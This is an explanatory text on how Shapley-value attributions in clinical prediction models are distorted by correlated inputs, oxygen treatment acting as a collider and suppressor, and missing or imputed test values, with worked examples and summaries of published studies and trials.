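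Grouping keeps the information and shares the credit among sets of inputs. One reason to do this is that Shapley values depend on how many inputs measure the same thing, as Kumar and colleagues show. The invented risk formula from earlier gave a patient +9 points for low blood pressure and +7 for fast breathing. Suppose the record now contains the breathing rate twice, once from the monitor and once from the nurse, always with the same number. The predictions do not change, but the conditional credit does:

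$$\phi_B=\tfrac13(14-8)+\tfrac23(24-12)=10,\qquad \phi_R=\phi_{R'}=\tfrac13(12-8)+\tfrac16(24-14)=3.$$

Credit for blood pressure rises from 9 points to 10, while credit for breathing falls from one bar of 7 to two bars of 3. Treating the two breathing rates as a single feature in the Shapley formula restores the original 9 and 7. If all the groups are independent, the marginal and conditional values for whole groups are also equal, because the method no longer has to separate inputs that move together.

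Aas and colleagues use a simpler grouping method, which calculates a value for each feature, uses a clustering program to find features that tend to move together, and adds up the values within each cluster. This reduced the 28 mortgage features to 12 groups. Grouping can reveal a cluster whose members each have too little credit to reach the top ten. But adding the values afterwards does not undo the effect of duplicates, since the two breathing rates would still total 6 instead of 7.

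Liu and Ungar combine related measurements before fitting the model in *Towards Cotenable and Causal Shapley Feature Explanations* (2021). They predicted survival in NHANES I, an American health survey, using random forests and marginal Shapley values. When systolic, diastolic and pulse pressure (systolic minus diastolic) were separate inputs, all three ranked below a poverty index. Pulse pressure ranked third when it was the only blood pressure input. A single combined blood pressure input ranked behind only age and gender. A reader who saw only the first ranking could easily have concluded that blood pressure hardly mattered.

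Liu and Ungar argue that grouped explanations also suit treatment better, because drugs such as diuretics do not act on systolic or diastolic pressure alone. This is a good reason to show one bar for blood pressure, but the bar does not necessarily show the effect of treatment, since a grouped input can still be a proxy for something else.

Combining inputs before fitting the model loses detail. Liu and Ungar's combined input is a sum of standardised values. Suppose the averages are 120 for systolic, 80 for diastolic and 40 for pulse pressure, with standard deviations of 20, 10 and 15. A patient at 126/59 scores 0.3 − 2.1 + 1.8 = 0, and a patient at 114/101 scores −0.3 + 2.1 − 1.8 = 0. Both get the same score as someone with an average 120/80, although their pulse pressures are 67 and 13. A pulse pressure as narrow as 13 can mean that the heart is pumping very little blood with each beat,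 but a model that receives only the sum can't distinguish this patient from the other two. Grouping the inputs after the fit, as Aas and colleagues do, lets the model use the detail but can still hide it from the reader, because contributions of +12 from one pressure and −10 from another appear as a total of +2.

Someone also has to decide how broad each group should be. During a serious infection, pulse, breathing, temperature and blood pressure all change together, so keeping the groups independent might require putting every vital sign into one bar, and a nurse could not tell from that bar where to look. Smaller groups are more informative but bring back some of the dependence. A group's label can also be misleading. Liu and Ungar's "cardiovascular risk" group consists of body mass index, cholesterol and race, so a doctor could not tell whether a high value came from something treatable.

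## Why are oxygen measurements especially easy to misread?

Like other vital signs, oxygen measurements change together during an illness. They are also linked by treatment. When a patient's oxygen level falls, a nurse gives more oxygen and the level rises. A seriously ill patient can therefore have the same oxygen reading as a healthy visitor.

### How illness and treatment affect the readings

The fraction of oxygen in the air a patient breathes is called the FiO2. In room air it is 21%. Staff can raise it by setting it on a ventilator, or by giving oxygen through a mask or nasal tube at a flow measured in litres per minute. The same flow gives a lower FiO2 to a patient who breathes fast and deeply, because that patient draws in more room air, which dilutes the oxygen.

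Oxygen passes from the lungs into the blood, where most of it binds to haemoglobin. PaO2 is the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood, and measuring it requires a blood sample. SpO2 is a fingertip sensor's estimate of saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen, and the sensor can be wrong. Haemoglobin can hold only a limited amount of oxygen, so saturation levels off as the pressure rises. It is about 75% at a PaO2 of 40 mmHg, 91% at 60, 98% at 100 and almost 100% at 200. Saturation is therefore nearly the same at a PaO2 of 150 as at 400, and can't be used to tell them apart.

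*Restrictive Oxygen Use Did Not Improve Outcomes in the UK ROX Study* (Skrifvars and Aneman, 2025) gives a PaO2 of 60 mmHg and a saturation of 90% as common thresholds for low oxygen, because below them a small further drop in pressure greatly reduces the amount of oxygen in the blood. Staff almost always give oxygen to patients with low levels, although no randomised trial has demonstrated a benefit.

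Pneumonia lowers PaO2 because some of the blood flows past air sacs that are full of fluid. Patients usually breathe faster as a result. Staff on an ordinary ward try to keep saturation normal but don't set a patient's breathing rate, so breathing rate can be a more direct sign of illness than saturation.

In a causal graph of this situation, lung disease affects saturation, breathing rate and the risk of death. Oxygen flow affects FiO2, which affects PaO2, which in turn affects saturation. Saturation is therefore a collider, a common effect of the disease and the oxygen given.

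Saturation also has an arrow back to flow, because the nurse reads the monitor and adjusts the oxygen. The causal graphs that Martin and Haufe use cannot contain loops, so each variable must appear once for each point in time. Suppose a patient with pneumonia has a saturation of 88% on room air at 9:00. A nurse starts oxygen at 4 litres per minute, and by 9:30 the saturation is 95%. By 14:00 the pneumonia has spread and the saturation is down to 90%, so the nurse doubles the flow, which brings it back to 95%. The lungs are now much worse than at 9:30, but the saturation is the same and only the flow measurement differs.

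### A harmless treatment that appears to raise risk

A small invented model shows what this does to an explanation. Let L be the severity of lung disease, F the oxygen flow and S the saturation, each measured from its average in arbitrary units. Severity and flow are independent, each with a variance of 1, and

$$S=F-L+\text{noise},$$

where the noise has a variance of 0.25. The risk of death depends only on severity. It is 20% on average and rises by 5 percentage points with each unit of L.

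The model receives F and S but not L, so it has to estimate L. Subtracting saturation from flow gives F − S = L − noise, which is a noisy reading of severity. This reading has a variance of 1.25, of which severity contributes 1, so the best estimate multiplies it by 1/1.25:

$$\hat L=0.8\,(F-S)=0.8F-0.8S.$$

The predicted risk is therefore 20 + 4F − 4S. Each unit of flow adds 4 points, although flow causes no disease and no deaths. Two patients with average saturation, one with flow one unit above average and the other one unit below, have predicted risks of 24% and 16%. These predictions are correct on average, because a patient who needs more oxygen to reach the same saturation probably has worse lungs.

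This is collider bias because flow and severity, which are unrelated in the whole population, become related among patients with the same saturation. For the patient at 24%, flow gets positive credit under both rules for dividing credit between related inputs. Marginal Shapley values give +4 to flow and 0 to saturation, while conditional values give +2 to each.

Turning this patient's oxygen down by one unit would also lower saturation by one unit, so the prediction would correctly stay at 24%. The +4 describes a change in flow with saturation held fixed, which no nurse can bring about by adjusting the flow alone. A reader who overlooks this might wrongly conclude that turning the oxygen down would make the patient safer.

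Even a helpful treatment can look harmful in this way. If each unit of flow also lowered the risk of death by 1 point, the model's weight on flow would be 4 − 1 = +3.

Dropping flow to fix the explanation would make the model worse. Saturation alone explains 44% of the variation in severity and flow alone explains none, but together they explain 80%. Flow helps because it lets the model remove the effect of treatment from the saturation reading. Statisticians call a variable that helps in this way a suppressor. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature salience* that the best possible model has to use suppressors, because they remove irrelevant variation from the informative features.

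### When staff respond to the illness

Real flow depends on how ill the patient is. Staff respond to earlier saturation readings, but a simple way to represent this is to let flow depend directly on severity. Suppose F = rL + u, where u is the part of flow unrelated to severity, with a variance of 1, and r is how strongly staff respond. With r = 0 this is the previous example. The best estimates of severity are then:

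| Staff response | From flow alone | From saturation alone | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (r = 0) | 0 | −0.44S | 0.80F − 0.80S |
| Partial (r = 0.5) | 0.40F | −0.33S | 0.86F − 0.76S |
| Full (r = 1) | 0.50F | 0 | 0.83F − 0.67S |

Staff give sicker patients more oxygen, so oxygen flow by itself predicts severity. This is confounding by indication, which also made steroids look dangerous in the flu data, and it occurs in addition to the collider bias.

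Saturation changes in the opposite direction. When staff respond fully, the extra oxygen exactly cancels the effect of the disease, so saturation alone is useless for estimating severity. A researcher who tested the features one at a time might discard it. But saturation still gets a weight of −0.67 when the model also includes flow, because a high saturation at a given flow suggests that the patient is getting more oxygen than the illness requires.

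As with asthma, the attributions therefore depend on hospital policy as well as on the disease.

### The breakfast example

Martin and Haufe give an example with the same structure, in which a patient eats breakfast before a glucose test for diabetes. Diabetes and carbohydrate intake both raise the glucose reading, so glucose is the collider and carbohydrate intake is the suppressor. We can calculate the Shapley value of carbohydrate intake from their equation.

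Take the earlier case of a glucose reading of 149 after a breakfast with 110 grams of carbohydrate. The probability of diabetes is 15% with neither fact known, with only the breakfast known, and with both known. With only the glucose known it is 91%. The credit in percentage points is

$$\phi_{\text{carb}}=\tfrac12(15-15)+\tfrac12(15-91)=-38,\qquad \phi_{\text{glucose}}=\tfrac12(91-15)+\tfrac12(15-15)=+38.$$

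A display would show a large breakfast lowering this patient's probability of diabetes by 38 percentage points. Martin and Haufe call it absurd to interpret such a result causally, and they propose a version of the Shapley value that uses a causal graph and assigns carbohydrate a contribution of zero.

Carbohydrate looks protective and oxygen looks harmful because only carbohydrate moves its collider in the same direction as the disease. Carbohydrate and diabetes both raise glucose, so the more carbohydrate a patient has had, the less diabetes accounts for a given reading. Oxygen raises saturation while lung disease lowers it, so a patient on more oxygen must have worse disease to produce the same reading.

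Martin and Haufe also give an example where the error is harder to spot than in the claim that a big breakfast prevents diabetes. In a second simulation, the patient has fasted, and the features are glucose, average blood sugar and body mass index. A high body mass index raises the risk of type 2 diabetes, and it gets positive credit when considered alone. But it also raises both blood sugar readings directly, so diabetes is less likely at a higher body mass index when the readings are the same. Its overall credit is negative. A reader would need to know the causal structure to notice that the sign is wrong.

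### How clinical models rank oxygen measurements

In the Queensland comparison, one of three explanations of a deterioration model ranked oxygen flow second, while the other two ranked oxygen saturation second and left flow out of their top five. Other models also differ in which oxygen measurement is rated more important.

In *Development and validation of an early warning model for hospitalized COVID-19 patients*, Smit, Krijthe and colleagues (2022) studied 3,514 admissions to six Dutch hospitals. Their random forest predicted whether a patient would go to intensive care or die unexpectedly within 24 hours. SHAP ranked oxygen saturation divided by oxygen flow as the most important feature, followed by breathing rate, temperature, length of stay and oxygen flow itself.

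Saturation alone barely distinguished patients who went to intensive care, whose median was 95%, from those who went home, whose median was 96%. The median oxygen flow was 6 litres per minute in the first group and 3 in the second, as one would expect if staff were holding saturation steady.

The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a British points system for vital signs, counts whether a patient is on extra oxygen but not how much. When Smit and colleagues gave a model only the NEWS inputs, it predicted about as well as NEWS itself. Adding the ratio of oxygen saturation to oxygen flow made it about as good as the full model with 18 features, so the amount of oxygen is useful for prediction.

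However, 539 of the admissions ended in intensive care and only two in unexpected death, so the model mainly predicts a decision by doctors. Smit and colleagues note that no universal guideline governs this decision, which also depends on the doctor and the number of free beds. When doctors decide, they can see how much oxygen a patient is getting. Oxygen flow may therefore appear important partly because it influences the decision, apart from what it indicates about the lungs.

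Death as an outcome is less open to this problem. Patel, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Mortality Prediction Using SaO2/FiO2 Ratio Based on eICU Database Analysis*, predicted deaths in intensive care from the records of more than 33,000 American patients. Three feature-ranking methods, including SHAP, all put the ratio of saturation to FiO2 first among the oxygen measurements. PaO2 averaged 130 mmHg in survivors and 131 in patients who died, but FiO2 averaged 57% in survivors and 74% in those who died. Here too, the patients who died needed much more oxygen to reach the same level in the blood.

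The leading ratio is hard to interpret because Patel and colleagues took the first saturation recorded for each admission, but took FiO2 from the worst blood sample of the first day. The ratio may therefore divide a morning saturation by an evening FiO2, in which case it does not describe the lungs at either time.

In another hospital, oxygen hardly mattered to the model. Lashen, St John and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Models Versus the National Early Warning Score System*, predicted deterioration within 24 hours among 16,901 patients in Abu Dhabi. The average size of the SHAP values was 0.018 for temperature and 0.015 for breathing rate, compared with 0.003 for saturation and 0.000 for extra oxygen. This does not show that needing oxygen is harmless there, because only about 2% of the observations came from patients recorded as being on oxygen. The feature was a yes or no, and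 Lashen and colleagues treated a missing entry as no. When a feature is almost always zero, its SHAP values can't be large on average, even if it is important for the few patients who have it.

### Is oxygen itself harmful?

An association between high FiO2 and death could be partly causal, because too much oxygen can damage the lungs. De Jonge, Peelen and colleagues looked for such harm in 36,307 ventilated patients in 50 Dutch intensive care units (*Association between administered oxygen, arterial partial oxygen pressure and mortality*, 2008). After adjustment for age, consciousness, type of admission, hospital and a general severity score, each 10-percentage-point increase in FiO2 on the first day was associated with 12% higher odds of death.

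PaO2 had a U-shaped relationship with mortality. Compared with patients whose PaO2 was between about 67 and 80 mmHg, the odds of death were 1.12 times as high below that range and 1.23 times as high at 123 mmHg or more. In a smaller analysis of 3,322 patients' whole stays, the odds of death were 1.63 times as high for each 10-point increase in average FiO2, but high PaO2 no longer had a clear association with mortality.

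The paper argues that poor lung function cannot explain the FiO2 result, because the association remained after adjustment for the ratio of PaO2 to FiO2. That argument is weak because neither analysis adjusted for later changes in lung function. The first-day analysis left the ratio out, since all three numbers came from the same blood sample, and the whole-stay analysis included only the first day's ratio. Patients whose lungs got worse later would have needed more oxygen and been more likely to die, regardless of the oxygen's own effect.

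Both analyses also compared patients with similar PaO2. As in the invented example, the patients who need more oxygen have worse lungs, so FiO2 would predict death even if the extra oxygen were harmless. De Jonge and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the association may not be causal. They suggest that doctors may have deliberately given more oxygen to patients in whom they noticed signs of severity that the data did not capture.

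Randomised trials avoid this problem. The largest one with results is UK-ROX, reported in *Conservative Oxygen Therapy in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adult Patients* (Martin, Gould and colleagues, 2025). It assigned 16,500 patients on ventilators either to the lowest FiO2 that would keep saturation at 90% or to usual care. The first group received 29% less supplemental oxygen. Within 90 days, 35.4% of them had died, compared with 34.9% in usual care. After adjustment, the lower-oxygen group had 0.7 more deaths per 100 patients, with a 95% interval from 0.7 fewer to 2.0 more.

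A rough calculation shows how far the trial's result is from what a causal reading of the Dutch data would predict. The typical FiO2 was 31% in the low-oxygen group and 35% in usual care. If each extra 10 points of FiO2 really multiplied the odds of death by 1.63, the 4-point reduction should have lowered mortality from 34.9% to about 30.6%. The trial clearly rules out a benefit of that size. With the first-day figure of 1.12, mortality should have fallen to about 33.9%, which is only just outside the trial's interval, so the trial is only weak evidence against that estimate. The trial also tested lower oxygen levels than those in the Dutch study, where FiO2 averaged 50%.

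In Patel's data, patients who died had lower oxygen saturation than survivors. But deliberately lowering saturation in the UK-ROX trial did not clearly increase deaths. Average saturation was 93.3% in the low-oxygen group and 95.1% in usual care. This does not mean that much lower levels are safe, since staff in both groups avoided them.

Other trials have mostly had similar results. *Precision Oxygen Therapy in the Intensive Care Unit* cites a meta-analysis of 13 earlier trials with 10,632 patients and reports its risk ratio for death within 90 days as 1.01 (95% interval 0.95 to 1.08).

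Some earlier studies had suggested that less oxygen might protect the brain after cardiac arrest. *Conservative Oxygen Targets in Mechanically Ventilated Patients (OXY-BREATHES)*, another meta-analysis, still described a possible benefit for these patients. A larger trial, reported in the American College of Cardiology's *LOGICAL* (2026), then found none. In that trial, 1,840 unresponsive patients received either just enough oxygen to keep saturation above 90%, or an FiO2 of at least 30% with no upper limit on saturation. After six months, 38% of the first group and 40% of the second had survived with a good recovery, a difference that chance could easily produce.

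A few trials did find differences. The review *Heterogeneity of treatment effect* describes one in which patients with septic shock breathed pure oxygen for 24 hours. The researchers stopped it early because this group had more serious complications and more deaths, although the difference in deaths could have been due to chance. In another trial, COVID-19 patients with very low oxygen levels spent more days alive without life support when doctors aimed for a PaO2 of 60 mmHg instead of 90. Very high doses may therefore be harmful, and the best target may differ between illnesses. The Mega-ROX trial, which has enrolled 40,000 patients according to the Medical Research Institute of New Zealand, includes separate studies of sepsis and brain injury.

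When an attribution gives FiO2 a large share of a patient's risk, these results suggest that most of that share reflects the illness that made the oxygen necessary. They do not support turning the oxygen down on the basis of the attribution.

### Do combined measures make explanations clearer?

Since flow and saturation are hard to interpret separately, it seems sensible to combine them. This works perfectly in the invented example, where the model needs only F − S. A display could replace the misleading bar for oxygen alone with one bar for F − S, labelled as the oxygen a patient needs relative to the saturation reached. If a nurse raises the flow, saturation rises by the same amount, so the bar does not change. The bar follows the state of the lungs instead.

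The ratio of saturation to FiO2 is less reliable because saturation levels off. A person with healthy lungs and a saturation of 97% on room air has a ratio of 97/0.21 = 462. If staff give this person 50% oxygen as a precaution, saturation can rise only to 100%, so the ratio falls to 200. In Patel's model, the risk of death rises as the ratio drops below about 200 (the paper's abstract mistakenly has "above"), so the treatment alone moves this person to the edge of the dangerous range. The ratio of PaO2 to FiO2 has less of this problem because PaO2 keeps rising with more oxygen, but measuring it requires a blood sample.

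Much of what the saturation ratio measures is the oxygen treatment. In Patel's data, dividing the average saturation by the average FiO2 gives 168 for survivors and 123 for patients who died. With the survivors' average saturation, the patients who died would still have had a ratio of only 129, so FiO2 accounts for 39 of the 45 points between the groups. In Smit's data, the median flow doubled while the median saturation differed by one point, so the treatment accounts for almost all of the difference.

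Patients with the same ratio can also need different care. A patient with a saturation of 88% on 44% oxygen has a ratio of 200, and so does a patient with a saturation of 100% on 50% oxygen. The first may need more oxygen now, while the second may manage with less. A model that receives only the ratio gives it the same credit in both cases.

Combined measures are more useful for describing how ill patients are before a treatment decision. UK-ROX adjusted for the ratio of PaO2 to FiO2 at randomisation, before the oxygen policy under test could affect it. A bedside model, however, recalculates its score after every change in treatment, so if its display shows a ratio of saturation to the oxygen given, it should also show both values.

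## What do missing values do to an explanation?

Staff mostly take the blood sample for PaO2 from patients whose breathing worries them, so the value is missing for other patients. A missing value differs from an incorrect entry and from a missing feature, such as the infection on ward B, which the model receives for no patient. Most models need a number for every input, so developers fill the gaps with estimates. Explanations then give these estimates credit for the prediction, as they do measured values.

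The number of missing values depends partly on when the model makes its predictions. In *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021) built sepsis models from one set of hospital records, using four rules for timing the predictions. Under three of the rules, between 34% and 43% of the values for each vital sign were missing. Under the fourth, which timed predictions to clinical demand, at most 6% were missing.

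### Three kinds of missing value

The usual classification comes from the statistician Donald Rubin and depends on what determines whether a value is missing.

- **Missing completely at random:** gaps have nothing to do with the patient. For example, a laboratory drops a tray of blood samples.
- **Missing at random:** gaps depend only on information in the record. Doctors might measure lactate, a marker of poor oxygen supply to the tissues, more often in older patients but otherwise without regard to how ill they seem. Among patients of the same age, the missing lactates would then be similar to the measured ones.
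- **Missing not at random:** gaps depend on the missing value itself, even among patients with the same recorded information. A doctor orders a lactate test because a patient looks grey and clammy, but nobody writes that down. The missing lactates are then lower than the measured ones, even among patients whose records look the same.

If M = 1 means that a value is missing, the probability of a gap is P(M = 1) when values are missing completely at random and P(M = 1 | recorded data) when they are missing at random. When values are missing not at random, the probability still depends on the missing value after accounting for the recorded data. You can't tell from a dataset whether its values are missing at random or not at random, because the comparison requires the missing values.

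### When ordering a test predicts the outcome

Missing values can help a model predict. Suppose doctors on a ward of 1,000 patients order a lactate test for the 200 who worry them most. Of those 200, 40 die (20%), compared with 24 of the other 800 (3%). A model can separate these groups using only whether the test was ordered, without seeing the result. The average risk is 6.4%, so an accurate attribution gives this feature +13.6 percentage points for a tested patient and −3.4 for an untested one. But cancelling the test would save no lives, because the test doesn't cause the deaths.

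Missingness is informative when whether a value was recorded predicts the outcome. This resembles confounding by indication, except that the doctor is choosing a test rather than a treatment. How much a test order adds to the prediction depends on the model's other features. If doctors ordered the test based only on breathing rate, and the model already used breathing rate correctly, the order would add nothing. The order is useful to the extent that it reflects something the doctor noticed that isn't in the record.

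Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, measured how strongly the amount of data in a patient's record depends on health. They studied 10,000 patients who had an anaesthetic at one of three New York hospitals, and counted the days with laboratory results and the days with medication orders in the previous year. They measured health by the anaesthetist's grade, from 1 for a healthy patient to 4 for severe disease that constantly threatens life. After adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis, procedure and type of admission, patients in grade 4 had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders as those in grade 1. The grade does not come from the record alone, because the anaesthetist also examines the patient, but it is not fully independent of the record, because a test can reveal disease that leads to a worse grade.

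Dropping patients with incomplete records therefore biases the sample. A quarter of these patients had no laboratory results, and a study that required at least one would tend to exclude healthier patients.

A model can predict complications to some extent from the pattern of measurements alone. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained on 39 routine blood measurements from 3,905 patients with ovarian cancer or multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The network predicted which of 162 complications would newly appear in a patient's record within two years, with an average AUC of 0.734, where 0.5 is chance. A model that received only the number of measurements and the time they spanned, without any results, reached 0.649.

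The full network seems to depend heavily on the test results themselves, so the pattern may not account for most of its accuracy. Only 43% of the possible values were present, but the developers filled every gap and marked every value as present, so the network could tell how many days had measurements and how far apart they were, but not which tests doctors had ordered. When the researchers mixed up which result belonged to which test, the AUC fell to 0.57, although the number and spacing of the days stayed the same. Lübberstedt and colleagues also point out that laboratories run many tests as fixed panels. A sodium value usually shows that someone ordered the panel, not that anyone suspected a problem with sodium.

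### Heart rates of zero

In the pneumonia data from the asthma example, a value appears as zero if staff did not measure it or assumed it was normal. Caruana and colleagues found a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients and no recorded heart rate between 40 and 120. A patient with a pulse of 80 therefore has the same recorded heart rate, zero, as a patient whose pulse nobody took.

Their model's curve shows a high risk for rates of 10 to 30 and 125 to 200, and is flat between 40 and 120, where there are no patients. Two other curves have the same problem. Most patients have a zero for blood urea nitrogen, and the model gives them a reduced risk, probably because doctors did not order the test for people who looked healthy. The model also gives a low risk to a breathing rate of zero, as it does to rates of 20 to 28.

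In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 90 have an abnormal heart rate on record, and 27 of them (30%) die. The other 910 have a zero in place of a missing value, and 82 of them (9%) die. The average risk is 10.9%, so an accurate explanation shows a heart rate of zero lowering the risk by 1.9 points. That reduction reflects the staff's decision not to record a heart rate, whereas an actual heart rate of zero would mean cardiac arrest.

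The zero can also hide a large difference between patients. Of the 910, perhaps 700 had a normal pulse and 42 of them died (6%), while the other 210 arrived too ill for a routine examination and 40 of them died (19%). Both groups get the same −1.9, but separate codes for "normal" and "not measured" would give them −4.9 and +8.1.

Finally, the curve can give wrong risks when recording habits change. If another hospital records every heart rate, a tree that learned to separate zeros from recorded values would put a healthy patient with a pulse of 80 in the group with a 30% risk. Caruana and colleagues say it is unclear what risk a model should predict in this range.

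### Where each method puts the credit

Instead of using zero, developers can choose a more plausible value, a flag, or a model that accepts gaps. Each puts the credit in a different place. Take a simple invented model with lactate L, which averages 2, and breathing rate R, which averages 18:

$$f(L,R)=10+4\,(L-2)+0.5\,(R-18).$$

Our patient breathes 28 times a minute and has never had a lactate test.

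**Mean filling** replaces the missing lactate with the average of 2. Lactate then gets no credit, breathing gets +5, and the predicted risk is 15%.

**Multiple imputation** estimates the missing value several times from the patient's other data, with random variation to reflect the uncertainty. If patients who breathe this fast have an average lactate of 3, the estimates might be 2.2, 3.0 and 3.8. The credit for lactate is then +0.8, +4 and +7.2, which average +4. The predicted risk is 19%, which may well be more accurate than 15%. But the display would list a raised lactate that nobody measured, and that bar would be based entirely on the breathing rate, which also has its own bar of +5.

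A **missingness indicator** is an extra yes-or-no input that records whether a value is missing. Developers usually combine it with mean filling. Suppose that 80% of patients have no lactate test and that, with the other inputs equal, their risk is 5 percentage points lower. The model gains the term −5(M − 0.8), where M is 1 for a missing lactate and 0 for a measured one. Our patient's credits are 0 for lactate, −1 for the indicator and +5 for breathing, so the predicted risk is 14%. If a doctor orders the test and the result is exactly average, the indicator's credit changes to +4 and the predicted risk rises to 19%.

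XGBoost does not need missing values to be filled in. At each split, it sends all patients with a missing value down whichever branch gives the smaller training error. Suppose one split separates patients with lactate above 4 from the rest. Of all patients, 5% have a result above 4 and a risk of 40%, 15% have a lower result and a risk of 10%, and 80% are untested and have a risk of 5%. The average risk is 7.5%. The tree sends the untested patients to the lower branch, where the combined risk is 5.8%. The explanation therefore gives an untested patient −1.7 percentage points for lactate, the same as a patient with a reassuring result.

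Filling gaps during training can also change the model's weights. When developers fill gaps with a feature's mean, the filled values no longer vary with related inputs. In the earlier example of two standardised inputs with a correlation of 0.9, suppose that the outcome equals x₁ and that x₂ has no effect. With complete data, a regression gives them weights of 1 and 0. If half the x₁ values are missing completely at random and are filled with the mean, the weights become 0.32 and 0.76, because x₂ becomes a proxy for x₁, which is in effect a missing feature for half the patients.

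### Does better prediction give better Shapley values?

In *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether the filling method that predicts best, which a developer would naturally choose, also gives the most accurate explanation. They deleted between 20% and 80% of the values completely at random from four public datasets, one of them about diabetes. They then filled the gaps with six methods, fitted a linear regression and compared its Shapley values with those from a regression on the complete data. They also ran XGBoost on the data with the gaps left in.

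The method that predicted best often did not give the most accurate Shapley values. On Californian house prices with 20% of the values deleted, filling the gaps with random forests gave the smallest prediction error (0.174) and a Shapley-value error of 0.061. A method based on the bell curve had a larger prediction error (0.239) but a slightly smaller Shapley-value error (0.054). When 80% of the values were missing, XGBoost predicted best, but its Shapley-value error was 0.346, nearly five times that of the bell-curve method (0.073).

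Vo and colleagues conclude that using XGBoost directly on missing data can seriously harm explanations. But their comparison is unfair to XGBoost, because the "true" Shapley values come from a linear regression, and a tree-based model's would differ even with complete data. On the house-price data, XGBoost's error was about 0.35 whether 20% or 80% of the values were missing, so most of it probably came from the difference in model type. On the diabetes data, the error grew from 0.063 to 0.224, which is better evidence that missing values caused harm.

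The plots for individual cases are more worrying for XGBoost. With 40% of the values deleted, some houses in areas with no recorded income still received a contribution of about +1.6 from income. The researchers had deleted the values at random, so whether a value was missing was unrelated to a house's price.

Vo and colleagues also prove that, in a linear model with one input, a missing value filled with the average gets a Shapley value of zero. A feature's overall importance is the average size of its Shapley values, so it tends to fall as the feature is missing for more patients. If a test's Shapley values average 5 points in size among the 40% of patients who had it, and are zero for the rest, its overall importance is 2 points. Extra oxygen had low importance in the Abu Dhabi model for a similar reason.

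Missing values often affect whole groups of features, because hospitals run different tests. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features*, using data from American Alzheimer's centres. They explained models that predicted the score on a short test of memory and thinking from nine features. One "site" had 300 patients with complete data. Three others had about 3,750 patients each, but the researchers removed a different set of three features from each site's data.

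Adding the larger sites with mean filling made the estimates of feature importance worse for three of the four models:

| Error in the estimated importances | Linear model | Random forest | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 complete patients only | 6.83 | 8.54 | 7.35 | 7.07 |
| All sites, mean filling | 6.23 | 16.25 | 10.67 | 21.53 |
| All sites, no filling | 1.03 | 3.25 | 2.79 | 1.79 |

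With only 300 patients, most of the error came from chance. Mean filling almost removed the chance error but replaced it with a bias that more patients would not reduce. For the neural network, bias made up 21.09 of the total error of 21.53.

The last row is the researchers' method. At the site with complete data, it calculates importances and estimates how well the features recorded at another site predict each patient's contribution to the result. It then uses the other site's many patients to correct for chance differences in the small sample. The method needs enough patients with complete data, and in simulations it did badly with only 100. It also estimates importance across a population, so it does not help with a bedside list for one patient with missing values.

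Li and colleagues suggest that a more sophisticated filling method would not solve the problem, because multiple imputation did no better than mean filling in their simulations. But the features in those simulations were independent, so the recorded values contained no information about the missing ones. Vital signs and blood tests are usually related, so a better filling method might help with them.

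### Credit for tests that nobody did

Phantom attribution is credit that an explanation assigns to an input nobody observed for the patient. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) measured how much of it a realistic model produces. The study used 307 people with mild memory and thinking problems, 91 of whom developed Alzheimer's dementia within three years. All 307 had undergone four costly tests: an MRI scan, a PET scan for amyloid (a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease), a spinal fluid test and a genetic test.

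Kamalov hid every possible combination of the four tests, let a neural network predict and explain each case from what remained, and then restored the hidden results to see how the prediction changed. Age, sex, education and scores on memory tests always stayed visible. The phantom share is the part of the total credit, ignoring signs, that goes to the set M of missing tests:

$$\text{phantom share}=\frac{\sum_{k\in M}|\phi_k|}{\sum_{k}|\phi_k|}.$$

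In the lactate example, multiple imputation gave lactate 4 points and breathing 5, so the phantom share was 4/9, or 44%. The study compared five ways of dealing with a missing test:

| Method | Average phantom share | AUC with tests hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Mean filling | 17.8% | 0.881 |
| Multiple imputation | 22.6% | 0.892 |
| Mean filling with an indicator | 11.7% | 0.897 |
| A placeholder learned in training | 13.5% | 0.893 |
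| Leaving the test out of the input | 13.1% | 0.895 |

The phantom share ranged from 12% to 23%, while the differences in AUC were small enough to be due to chance. With all four tests missing, the share rose to between 28% and 45%. The PET scan received the most phantom credit. Restoring it also changed the prediction by at least 10 percentage points in 26% to 43% of cases, more often than restoring any other test. An explanation may therefore be least reliable when the most informative test is missing.

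The proof that a filled value gets zero credit applies to linear models, so it does not contradict the result for mean filling. Suppose that half of patients have an amyloid level of 0 and half have 100, and that a model predicts a 10% risk below 60 and 50% above it. The average prediction is 30%. A patient with no scan is given the average level of 50, and so a predicted risk of 10%. The missing scan therefore receives −20 percentage points of credit. If the attribution starts from an imaginary patient with average values instead of from the average prediction, the credit is zero. Kamalov found that the same change of starting point in the real data reduced the phantom share for mean filling from 17.8% to zero without changing the model. A phantom share therefore means little unless the study also reports the starting point.

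Kamalov suggests that some of the phantom credit may be legitimate, because the absence of a test can be informative. That is true in many hospitals, but the explanation does not fit the main experiment well. The networks learned from people who had had every test, and the researchers chose which results to hide, so a missing result gave no information about who would develop dementia.

### What language models wrote about the missing tests

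Some systems pass the attributions to a language model, which turns them into a short report for the doctor. Kamalov tested this with three small open models and a larger commercial one, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The models wrote 51,200 reports about 40 of the participants, under four sets of instructions. The first did not mention that any tests were missing, the second named the missing tests, and the third provided a template with a field for them. The fourth added a check of the statements in the completed template, with errors returned for correction.

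| Instructions | Missing tests that the report called missing: small models, Sonnet | Correct statements about whether a missing test would matter: small models, Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tests not mentioned | 48%, 90% | 39%, 17% |
| Missing tests named | 88%, 88% | 27%, 6% |
| Template | 85%, 95% | 41%, 82% |
| Template with checking | 84%, 95% | 69%, 99.9% |

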